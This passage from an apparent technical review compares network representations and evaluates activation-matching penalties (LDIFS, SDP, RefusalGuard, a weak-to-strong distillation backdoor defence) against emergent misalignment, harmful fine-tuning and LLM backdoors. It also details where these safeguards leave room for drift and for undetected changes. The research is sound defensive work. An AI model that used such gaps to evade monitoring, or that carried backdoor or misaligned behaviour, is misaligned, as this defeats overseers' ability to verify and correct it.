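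Something similar happened in trained networks. Two training runs of the same CIFAR-10 image classifier, which had a two-dimensional final layer, reached almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18. In one network the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. The KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which isn't small, so the pair shows only that equally good models can differ internally. On a simple artificial task, wider networks had closer output distributions and more similar representations, so size may make separately trained models more alike.

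Overseers therefore cannot rely on a KL penalty to hold even the last layer in place, and a penalty on activations adds a constraint that the KL penalty does not impose. But the theorem only covers which pairs of models can exist, and a model that starts as a copy of the reference has no obvious reason to rearrange its clusters.

### Minimal networks and hard tasks

Yamins and Nayebi are more optimistic about convergence. Their contravariance theory builds on Cao and Yamins's informal idea that, among networks of a given size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other. They conclude that convergence between minimal solutions to hard tasks is probably inevitable, and that the choice of similarity measure matters little in such cases.

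The theory assumes two networks with similar layered designs and neurons that apply either $\max(0,t)$ or its smooth version, $\log(1+e^t)$. The theory guarantees counterparts in the other network only for as many neurons as the task needs.

That number leaves out redundant neurons. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero contributes nothing, so the theory treats it as removable. A neuron that never crosses its threshold on the task's inputs is either zero or linear there, so the neighbouring linear step can absorb it. Exact duplicates don't count separately. With the smooth function, exact opposites and neurons whose combined effect is linear don't count separately either. This is sensible for studying the task, but an overseer may care most about neurons that the task doesn't need.

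Nielsen and colleagues' result does not contradict this, because their construction allows networks of any size, while contravariance theory covers only minimal ones. But it does point to a gap in the argument that a match spreads backwards through a minimal network. That argument starts from a linear match at the last layer. Exactly equal outputs would provide that match, given diversity, but nearly equal outputs may not. The outputs of two separately trained language models are at best nearly equal, and nobody has shown that such models are close to minimal.

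### Recurrent networks that solve one task in different ways

Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. Small ones are simple enough that researchers can work out how they solve a task, and can therefore compare the networks' computations as well as the geometry of their representations.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture, activation function, size, regularization and random seed. In one task, the network had to remember the last non-zero value, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. A typical solution had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of remembered values. A stable fixed point is a state the network stays in until new input arrives. The fixed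 points and the routes between them were very similar across architectures, but the geometry of the networks' representations was not. Similarity scores based on canonical correlation grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar groups. Trained and untrained networks of the same type could even score as more similar than trained networks of different types. A low geometric similarity score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two networks compute differently.

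The computation itself can also differ. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, first trained 40 ordinary networks to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated. The networks had different seeds and initial weight scales, but they all found the same solution, and each network's activity predicted the others' almost perfectly. Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks with a penalty on how well their activity linearly predicted that of an ordinary network. The penalty left out the part of the activity that feeds the output, since any correct solution must share it.

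The new networks solved the task with oscillating activity instead of the usual lines of fixed points. With the same method, networks also learned the three-channel memory task without settling into fixed points. Some of these solutions did better than the usual ones in difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

The ordinary networks had learned similar solutions because training favours simple ones, although the task allowed others. Two language models might resemble each other for the same reason. If so, an extra pressure in training could move one of them to a different solution without making it worse at the task. However, these tasks were easy, and contravariance theory predicts that easy tasks allow a wider range of solutions than hard ones.

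Qian and Pehlevan point out that a network can keep a version of the reference's solution in one part of its activity and add unrelated activity elsewhere. This can push CKA, and the score for predicting the network from the reference, arbitrarily close to zero. To avoid this, they penalized prediction in the other direction, from the new network to the reference. The problem also matters for oversight, because a network with a low CKA score may still contain a complete copy of the reference's solution.

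### Neurons shared across random seeds

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons across five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random seeds, conditions that should favour matches. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and paired each neuron in one model with the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. Because some correlation will arise by chance among tens of thousands of candidates, they subtracted from each result the best correlation that the neuron reached with directions in a randomly rotated layer. They called a neuron universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5.

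In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the threshold. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but most neurons were far from having a close counterpart.

The few universal neurons tend to be easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular letter, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up with five GPT-2 models, reports that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints, and that disabling them significantly increased the models' loss.

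These shares are hard to reconcile with a simple application of contravariance theory to GPT-2. Under the theory, most neurons would have counterparts if adjacent layers matched closely up to a linear map and the task used most of the neurons. Either the layers don't match closely enough, the task needs only a small share of the neurons, or the theory doesn't apply to these networks, whose neurons use a different activation function from the two it mainly covers.

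Two models can share many features even if they share few neurons, because a model can spread a feature over many neurons and use each neuron for several features. Two models could represent exactly the same features along different directions, and comparing single neurons would miss most of them.

### Pairing features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate these overlapping features. It takes an activation vector *h*, computes a much longer list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero, and reconstructs the vector from them:

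$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the function σ sets negative or small values to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ while keeping *z* sparse, either with a penalty or by keeping only the *k* largest entries (a "TopK" SAE).

Two SAEs don't list their features in the same order, so researchers have to pair the features before comparing them. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most with its own. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their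 top five tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs.

They then tested whether the paired features were related to one another in similar ways in both models, using two scores computed from the features' directions. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main components and measures how well a linear map aligns them. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between features in one model with those in the other. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the features at random. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. A linear map therefore aligns the two sets of features fairly well, but the distances between features agree only weakly across the models.

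Some groups of related features matched especially well. Between two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, 21 features for countries had a similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, but this result was not statistically significant.

These scores cover only the pairs that passed the filters, which select for similarity. The results are good evidence that the models share a set of features, but they do not show that the whole spaces are alike. The models were also closely related in most comparisons and always used the same tokenizer.

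A model and its fine-tuned version probably share more features than two separately trained models do. When Lan and colleagues compared one layer of Gemma-1-2B with the same layer of its instruction-tuned version, about half the feature pairs survived and SVCCA was 0.84. They also cite earlier work in which SAE features transferred from a base model to its fine-tuned version. These results favour using an earlier checkpoint of the same model as the trusted reference.

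A control experiment compared a trained Pythia-70M with a version whose weights were random apart from the embedding layer. Only about 1% of pairs survived, with very low similarity scores. The control is weaker than it looks because it used SAEs trained on 100 million tokens, while the standard Pythia SAEs were trained on about 8 billion. Even in the other comparisons, only 2% to 4% of pairs survived with these weaker SAEs. SAE quality affected the share of matched features at least as much as training the model did.

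### How much of the mismatch comes from the autoencoder

A cleaner test compares SAEs trained on the same activations of the same model, so any mismatch must come from the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed. They matched features between SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

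Two SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

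| Comparison | What differed | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 medium | Seed of the language model | 1.3% |
| Neurons in GPT-2 small | Seed of the language model | 4.2% |
| SAE features, Pythia-160M | Seed of the SAE only | 42% |
| SAE features, Llama 3 8B | Seed of the SAE only | 30% |
| SAE features, Gemma-1-2B and its tuned version | Fine-tuning, and the SAE | about 50% |
| SAE features, most pairs of different models | The language model, and the SAE | 10–30% |

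The rows use different matching rules, so subtracting one share from another doesn't show how much of a mismatch is real. The fine-tuned pair even has a higher share than two SAEs on the same model. But if an SAE recovers less than half of another SAE's features from the same activations, a 20% match between two language models is no evidence that the other 80% of their features differ.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied what the unmatched features contain. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed, and estimated how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features came back in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% came back in at most 5%. Longer training reduced this unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In an older type of SAE, only 0.3% of features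 were unstable, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of their variance instead of 89%.

The unstable features were mostly minor. On average they were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Automatic descriptions of them more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Disabling them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the team disabled four unstable features for every stable one to offset their lower activity.

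Much of the instability also seems to come from SAEs dividing the same space differently. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across seeds, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace each time. For example, one SAE could describe a plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane from positive amounts of its features. But the closest directions between the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would count no features as shared.

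This problem doesn't affect a representation-matching penalty, because the penalty compares the activations themselves. The two SAEs in the example describe the same activations, so the distance between those activations is zero. The ambiguity matters when overseers want to name the differences that remain after matching. Joint dictionaries, trained on two models at once, avoid the separate pairing step.

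Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way. They measured importance by the average loss on ordinary text, which a feature that activates only when a model recognizes a test would barely affect. Their SAEs were all trained on one model, so the experiment did not test whether one language model has features that another lacks. It does show that an unmatched feature is weak evidence of such a difference.

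### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis concerns the overall geometry of representations. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys earlier findings that are consistent with this, mostly from image networks. For example, networks that generalize well resemble each other more than overfitted ones do. Networks trained with labels and those trained without them have very similar middle layers but different final layers, which suggests that middle layers are better than final layers for matching models with different training objectives.

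Gröger and colleagues repeated the main test with 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 pairs of vision and language models, and applied their shuffling correction to the scores. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with a vision model from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry came from the width and depth of the larger models.

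A measure of *neighbour overlap* held up much better. For each input, it finds the ten nearest other inputs in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. Unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours on 1,024 inputs. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. The same inputs tended to be close together in different models, but the distances between them did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

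*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes what this contrast means, because CKA and neighbour overlap differ in what they compare as well as in scale. CKA depends on the sizes of similarities across all inputs, while neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are nearest. The contrast alone can't establish whether models agree locally but not globally, or agree on relations but not distances.

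Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that global convergence remains an open question, because correcting for taking the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. *Back into Plato's Cave*, another critique, found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs and concluded that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to the fixed number of neighbours. The ten nearest inputs are the closest 1% of a set of 1,000 but the closest 0.001% of a set of a million, so models must agree on much finer distinctions to have the same neighbours in the larger set.

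Representation matching requires much more than agreement on neighbours. Two models can agree on every input's nearest neighbours even when no linear map takes one model's activations to the other's, and a penalty on squared distance would still be large. However, these tests compared language models with vision models. Two language models trained on similar text probably have more in common, so the results may understate how useful one would be as a reference for the other.

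### How the choice of inputs changes the answer

Similarity scores also depend on which inputs researchers use. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA between 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets and checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. This often depended on the training objective. Similarity rankings carried over best for models trained on images without labels, and less well for models trained to classify images or to link them with text. Architecture and size did not seem to matter much. Scores varied most across datasets for pairs with middling average similarity.

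Models with more similar representations tended to perform more similarly on datasets from a single domain, but this correlation was consistently low on specialized datasets, such as medical images. Language models may be more consistent than vision models because most start by learning to predict text, but later training with different rewards could make them less consistent.

The amount of text matters especially for rare features. Lan and colleagues used 22,500 tokens to pair features in the Gemma models. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would probably not appear in such a sample, so no method could pair it. They found that changing the dataset and the number of tokens did not drastically alter their overall scores, as one would expect if common features dominate those scores.

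## Penalties that hold a model close to a trusted model during fine-tuning

Representation matching should be easiest when a model starts fine-tuning as a copy of its reference, because the penalty only has to keep the reference's features in place. But in a comparison of such defences, a penalty on the whole residual stream had almost no effect, while penalties on a few directions tied to refusal kept models refusing. Other researchers used a small clean model as the reference for a larger one that an attacker had tampered with, and found that matching hidden states helped far more than matching outputs.

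### LDIFS and emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, one each of insecure code, bad legal advice, bad medical advice and bad security advice. They then asked the model eight general questions, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

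One of the defences they tested was LDIFS, which adds the squared distance from the original model's activations to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\|\mathbf{x}_\theta-\mathbf{x}_{\theta_0}\|_2^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, and $\theta_0$ denotes the weights before fine-tuning. The vector $\mathbf{x}_\theta$ concatenates the residual-stream vectors from every fifth layer and every token position. Another defence used a KL penalty on the same training examples, with a weight of 0.1. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the general questions.

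| Fine-tuning data | No defence | LDIFS | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 3.64% | 0.38% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 26.75% | 2.21% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 20.21% | 1.58% |
| Security | 26.25% | 24.42% | 2.04% |

Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of the model's answers were misaligned. The KL penalty prevented over 90% of the misaligned answers on every dataset. LDIFS changed the share of misaligned answers by less than two percentage points, and on two datasets it increased the share. Each figure comes from a single run. Kaczér and colleagues also report 2.96% for the KL penalty on legal data at the same weight, which gives some idea of the noise.

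The KL penalty also worked on the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, where it cut misaligned answers after legal fine-tuning from 40.83% to 5.83%. The paper reports no LDIFS result at that size.

### Why LDIFS had no effect

The most likely explanation is that the weight was too small for the penalty to constrain anything. Kaczér and colleagues tried five weights from 0.01 to 1.0, and the results hardly changed. On medical data, for example, the share of misaligned answers stayed between 20.2% and 21.7%. They chose 1.0 for the main comparison because it was the largest value they tried.

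A penalty that keeps a model close to a trusted one should start to interfere with learning at some weight, but LDIFS never did. The model learned the narrow bad behaviour as thoroughly with the penalty as without it, giving misaligned answers to 51.3% of held-out medical questions compared with 51.7%. On an unrelated arithmetic task, it scored within one point of ordinary fine-tuning. The KL penalty had visible effects even at a weight of 0.01.

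Other explanations assume that LDIFS did reduce the distance. One is that it acted only on the fine-tuning examples, which did not include the general questions, although the KL penalty had the same limitation and still worked. Another is that squared distance might be the wrong measure, because it depends mostly on large differences and the features behind broad misalignment may be small. Kaczér and colleagues cite work that fits this idea. In one study, a few SAE features were enough to explain emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. In another, becoming broadly misaligned took a smaller change in the weights than becoming narrowly misaligned, so a penalty on overall change could favour broad misalignment.

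If the penalty had been strong but aimed at the wrong differences, though, it should have changed something else, such as how well the model learned its task. Comparing how far the activations moved with and without LDIFS would probably show whether the penalty was too weak, but Kaczér and colleagues do not report those distances. Their result is weak evidence against matching activations, because a much heavier penalty might have worked.

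### What the KL penalty cost

The KL penalty had the opposite problem, as it kept the model from learning new meanings for arithmetic operators. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with a task called OpSwap, which redefines the usual operators. In one version, + and × trade places, so 4 + 2 equals 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of the problems in the three redefined versions. With the KL penalty, it scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training, though it still solved 48% of the problems with standard operators.

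This penalty was probably stronger than its nominal weight of 0.1 suggests. Suppose the original model gives the new answer a probability *p*. Moving all the probability to that answer lowers the next-token loss by $-\log p$ and raises the KL divergence by the same amount. With a weight of 0.1, the reduction in loss would be ten times the added penalty. The complete failure to learn suggests that the two terms had different scales, perhaps because the code averaged one over tokens and summed the other. We therefore can't use the nominal weights to compare how strongly the KL penalty and LDIFS constrained the model.

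The penalties caused no such problem on a more realistic task. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. It scored 0% before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, 44.6% with the KL penalty and 39.5% with LDIFS. The model had a lot to learn, but probably had fewer confident habits to unlearn than in arithmetic.

In reinforcement learning, heavier KL penalties lowered the model's score more. Without a penalty, training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on school maths problems from 66.3% to 90.7%. With KL weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, the model scored 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%, the last of which is below its score before training.

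The KL penalty also suppressed the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data, which Kaczér and colleagues count as a drawback. Bad answers to held-out legal questions fell from 22.7% to 8.7%. With a lighter weight of 0.03 on code data, broad misalignment fell to 0.54% and the narrow behaviour barely changed. On medical data, the same weight left broad misalignment at 10.3%.

Adding data worked better than either penalty. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% extra harmless question-and-answer examples, choosing those that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. Broad misalignment fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model still learned both OpSwap and the narrow behaviour. Mixing in a small amount of data is therefore an alternative to a matching penalty. The protection from a KL penalty may also be temporary, since in work that Kaczér and colleagues cite,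 broad misalignment returned after a little further training without the penalty.

### The Safety-Direction Penalty

Two methods from 2026 ease the dilemma between tolerance and capability by penalizing movement only along directions tied to refusal.

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that became less safe after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless worked solutions to maths, coding and other reasoning problems. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. It did not rise for the Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma and Ministral models they tried, so they tested their penalty only on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

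To find a refusal direction, they took 520 harmful requests and paired each with a standard refusal and a compliant answer. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the original model's activations at the end of the refusal and at the end of the compliant answer. They scaled this average to length 1 to get $\hat S_l$, a direction that points from complying towards refusing. The Safety-Direction Penalty (SDP) then adds one term to the training loss:

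$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\Big(\big(h_l-h_l^{\text{ref}}\big)\cdot\hat S_l\Big)^2$$

*M* is the set of penalized layers, and the weight γ was 0.5 in the main runs. The reference activations come from the same model with its adapter switched off. Zhu and colleagues used CKA to measure how much ordinary fine-tuning had changed each layer. For *M*, they picked layers that had changed more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

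| Measure | Model | Before fine-tuning | After, no penalty | After, with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 3B | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 7B | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 3B | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 7B | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 3B | 4.2% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
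| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 7B | 10.4% | 10.8% | 15.0% |

SDP brought harmful compliance back to about its original level but lowered scores on science questions by a few points. Fine-tuning had hardly improved the reasoning scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether SDP would limit a large gain in ability.

The refusal figures also make the answers look safer than they were. The judge counted 270 of the 3B model's 300 answers as refusals, but 181 of those were repetitive loops of reasoning, and 56 of the loops contained some harmful material. The 7B model wrote out its reasoning on 18% of harmful requests, compared with 60% without the penalty. When it did write out its reasoning, its answers were harmful about as often as they were without the penalty (42% compared with 39%). SDP seems to have worked in that model mainly by suppressing the habit of writing out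 reasoning, which fine-tuning had just taught it.

Changing the weight had an erratic effect. With one run at each setting, the 3B model fulfilled 7.7% of harmful requests at a weight of 0.01, 18.0% at 0.1 and 10.0% at 0.5. If SDP worked as intended, a heavier weight should have done at least as well as a lighter one until it began to damage the model. Chance variation between runs may explain much of this pattern, and it could also have affected the main result.

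### Drift outside the penalized layers

Zhu and colleagues first penalized layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model. Movement along the refusal direction nearly disappeared in those layers, but harmful compliance fell only from 20.3% to 18.7%. Layers 27 to 35 still moved towards compliance, by an average of 3.0, compared with 2.8 without the penalty. When they penalized only layers 20 and 21, the average size of the movement in the next five layers was 2.8 times what it was without a penalty. Harmful compliance returned to 10.0% only after they extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32.

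Penalizing layers 15 to 19 was enough for the 7B model. When Zhu and colleagues extended the penalty to layer 23, harmful compliance rose from 11.3% to 19.3%, and movement in layer 24, the first layer after the penalty, more than doubled. They think the model needed the extra layers for ordinary learning, so penalizing them pushed the changes into later layers.

Even in the successful 7B run, the last three layers moved about as far towards compliance as they did without a penalty (−104.4 compared with −104.0). Zhu and colleagues attribute such large values in the final layers to the larger activations there. An overseer who looked only at those layers would have concluded that SDP had failed.

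SDP acted only on the reasoning examples but, encouragingly, it also stopped the movement on harmful requests. In the 7B model's penalized layers, the average on those requests went from −7.1 to almost zero. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the adapter, which changes the weights in the same way for every input. That makes transfer plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because the effect of a weight change depends on the activations it multiplies and can be zero on one kind of prompt and large on another.

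### RefusalGuard

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect several refusal directions at each layer. They freeze the original model and train small modules that edit its activations at chosen layers. The columns of a matrix $B_l$ are the refusal directions, which they extract from the original model before training and make perpendicular to one another, each with length 1. If $h_l$ is the activation before an edit and $\tilde h_l$ the activation after it, the loss is

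$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_l\mathbb{E}\,\big\|B_lB_l^\top(\tilde h_l-h_l)\big\|^2$$

Multiplying by $B_lB_l^\top$ keeps only the part of the edit that lies in the space of refusal directions, so the rest of the edit adds nothing to the penalty.

As a stress test, Asif and Amiri fine-tuned models on only ten harmful examples. The table compares an ordinary adapter with RefusalGuard on Llama-3.1-8B, using three sets of harmful requests. "Severe" is the share of answers rated at or near the maximum for harm.

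| Test set | Attack success, adapter | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Severe, adapter | Severe, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 70.5% | 0.9% | 67.0% | 21.0% |
| DirectHarm4 | 69.0% | 2.0% | 65.5% | 33.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 75.0% | 1.8% | 69.0% | 23.0% |

On AdvBench, a fifth of RefusalGuard's answers were rated severe, but fewer than 1% counted as successful attacks, and the two results are hard to reconcile. Both measures improved a great deal, though the drop in severe answers was much less dramatic than the drop in successful attacks.

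This comparison also mixes two changes, because the ordinary adapter alters the model's weights while RefusalGuard edits its activations. Asif and Amiri isolated the penalty in a separate experiment on the same model. With the editing modules and no penalty, attacks succeeded 41% of the time. A penalty weight of 0.1 reduced this to 12%, and a weight of 0.5 reduced it to 7%, the same rate as before fine-tuning. The model's score on useful tasks fell from 78.1% without the penalty to 77.2% at the lower weight and 74.9% at the higher one. Safety improved with each increase in the weight, which makes this better evidence for a targeted penalty than the erratic results for SDP.

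RefusalGuard also helped when the fine-tuning data was harmless. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained with an ordinary adapter on maths, medical questions or general instructions, between 33% and 40% of attacks succeeded. With RefusalGuard, 3.5% to 5.5% succeeded, and accuracy on the new task was about two points lower. The drop in accuracy was larger after training on the ten harmful examples, when the model solved 67% of school maths problems with RefusalGuard and 76% with the ordinary adapter.

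### What the refusal penalties leave free

LDIFS, SDP and RefusalGuard all penalize a quantity of the same form:

$$\big\|P\,(h-h^{\text{ref}})\big\|^2$$

For LDIFS, *P* is the identity, so the penalty includes every difference. For SDP, *P* keeps only the component along $\hat S_l$, and for RefusalGuard it keeps only the part in the refusal space. If fine-tuning moves a residual-stream vector by a distance of 10, with a component of 2 along the refusal direction, the squared distance is 100 for LDIFS but only 4 for SDP. Training can reduce the SDP term to zero and still leave a movement of about 9.8 in other directions.

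This comparison also helps explain why LDIFS had no effect. In the 7B model, SDP divided a weight of 0.5 among five layers, and the resulting weight of 0.1 per layer was enough to stop nearly all movement along the refusal direction. At a weight of 1.0, LDIFS as written would resist movement in every direction ten times as strongly, so it should have nearly frozen the layers it covered. But if the code averaged over the vector's 3,584 components instead of summing them, LDIFS would resist movement in any one direction about 360 times more weakly than SDP. The two experiments used the same base model but different layers, data and learning rates, so this is only circumstantial evidence that the weight was too low.

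SDP constrains only one of the 3,584 dimensions at each penalized layer of the 7B model. That leaves the model plenty of room to learn, but a low penalty is almost no evidence about unwanted computation that doesn't involve refusal. The broadly misaligned answers in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments were replies to general questions, most of which a safe model would answer rather than refuse, so holding the refusal directions fixed might not prevent them. SDP's single direction also comes from one fixed refusal text, so it may not cover every way a model declines a request.

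RefusalGuard can also miss changes to the refusal directions because it compares each activation with its value just before the edit, not with a separate run of the original model. An edit at layer 8 could avoid the refusal directions but still alter how the frozen layers after it change activations along those directions by layer 16. The penalty at layer 16 would not count that change because it would already be present before the edit there. In practice, the refusal space stayed fairly close to the original. On a scale from 0 (the same space) to 1 (a completely different one), it moved by 0.11 with RefusalGuard and by 0.31 with the editing modules alone.

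### A small clean teacher for a backdoored model

An earlier checkpoint is a poor reference if an attacker has already tampered with it. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that an attacker trains a model to show only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, used a different model as the reference. Their method, W2SDefense, assumes that the defenders have clean training data for their task and a small model, such as BERT or GPT-2, that nobody has tampered with. They don't need to know the trigger. They first fine-tune all of the small model's weights on the task, which makes it the teacher. They then train the large backdoored model, the student, through an adapter with a loss that has three terms:

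$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}+\gamma\,\text{mean}\,\|h_s-h_t\|^2$$

The first term compares the student's answers with the correct labels. The second compares the student's output probabilities with the teacher's, and the third compares the student's final hidden states, $h_s$, with the teacher's, $h_t$.

The teacher's vectors have fewer entries than the student's, so Zhao and colleagues add a linear layer to the teacher to expand them. The map therefore runs from teacher to student, the opposite of a forward map, and extra structure in the student's final state does increase the penalty. If the teacher's vectors have 1,000 entries and the student's have 4,000, a perfect match confines the student's final states to at most 1,000 dimensions. The penalty does not constrain the student's earlier layers.

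In sorting film reviews into positive and negative, ordinary adapter training left one type of backdoor working 99.8% of the time in Llama 3. W2SDefense reduced this to 2.2%, and accuracy on clean reviews hardly changed (95.8% compared with 96.1%). The defence was weaker in sorting news into four topics, where the hardest of three backdoor types still worked between 16% and 47% of the time, depending on the model.

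Zhao and colleagues also removed terms from the loss to see which ones mattered. The table shows how often another type of backdoor still worked on the film reviews.

| Terms in the loss | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Labels and teacher's outputs | 84.3% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Labels and teacher's hidden states | 5.4% | 5.8% | 32.6% |
| All three | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

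Most of the benefit came from the hidden-state term. Copying the teacher's outputs helped a little in two models and not at all in the third. The drop in accuracy was modest. Qwen2.5 scored 96.4% on clean reviews when trained with labels only and 94.1% with all three terms.

This is the clearest evidence here that matching activations can achieve something that matching outputs doesn't. It is surprising because none of the training examples contained the trigger. The backdoored model already answered clean examples correctly, so training it to match the labels and the teacher's outputs probably changed it little. But its hidden states started far from the teacher's, so the third term forced a large change on every example, and the backdoor may not have survived it. The LDIFS penalty, by contrast, starts at zero and resists change.

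If that explanation is right, the teacher's trustworthiness may matter less than how much it forces the student to change. Zhao and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 instead of BERT as the teacher, but both teachers were clean and fine-tuned on the task. Training the student to match an untrained network would help test this. If that also removed the backdoor, the teacher's learned features would not be essential.

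The teacher's small size did not cause problems in these tests. With a BERT-sized teacher, the defence reduced a backdoor's success rate from 98.7% to 4.5% in a student with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 100% to 3.4% in one with 14 billion. When Zhao and colleagues applied the method to large models without backdoors, average accuracy rose by 0.12 points. The correct labels let the student improve on the teacher, and small models can learn to classify short texts well. These results are weak evidence about students with abilities that the teacher lacks, because the final states of such students would need dimensions that a perfect match rules out.

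### Transferring behaviour through geometry

In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler also train a student to resemble a better-behaved teacher, but they match the overall structure of the teacher's representations instead of its individual activations. They hypothesize that properties such as robustness and safety depend partly on how a model arranges its representations of different inputs relative to one another. The student keeps its own task loss, and a second term penalizes differences between its arrangement and the teacher's.

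In Pogoncheff and Beyeler's main image experiment, the teacher recognizes images despite corruptions such as noise or blur, but it learned from a different dataset than the student. The student does well on its own dataset until the images are corrupted. The method aims to transfer the teacher's robustness without collecting more data for the student. They report that this works, and that combining the method with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on human preferences, also makes small language models safer. The DPO result does not by itself show how much the geometry term contributed.

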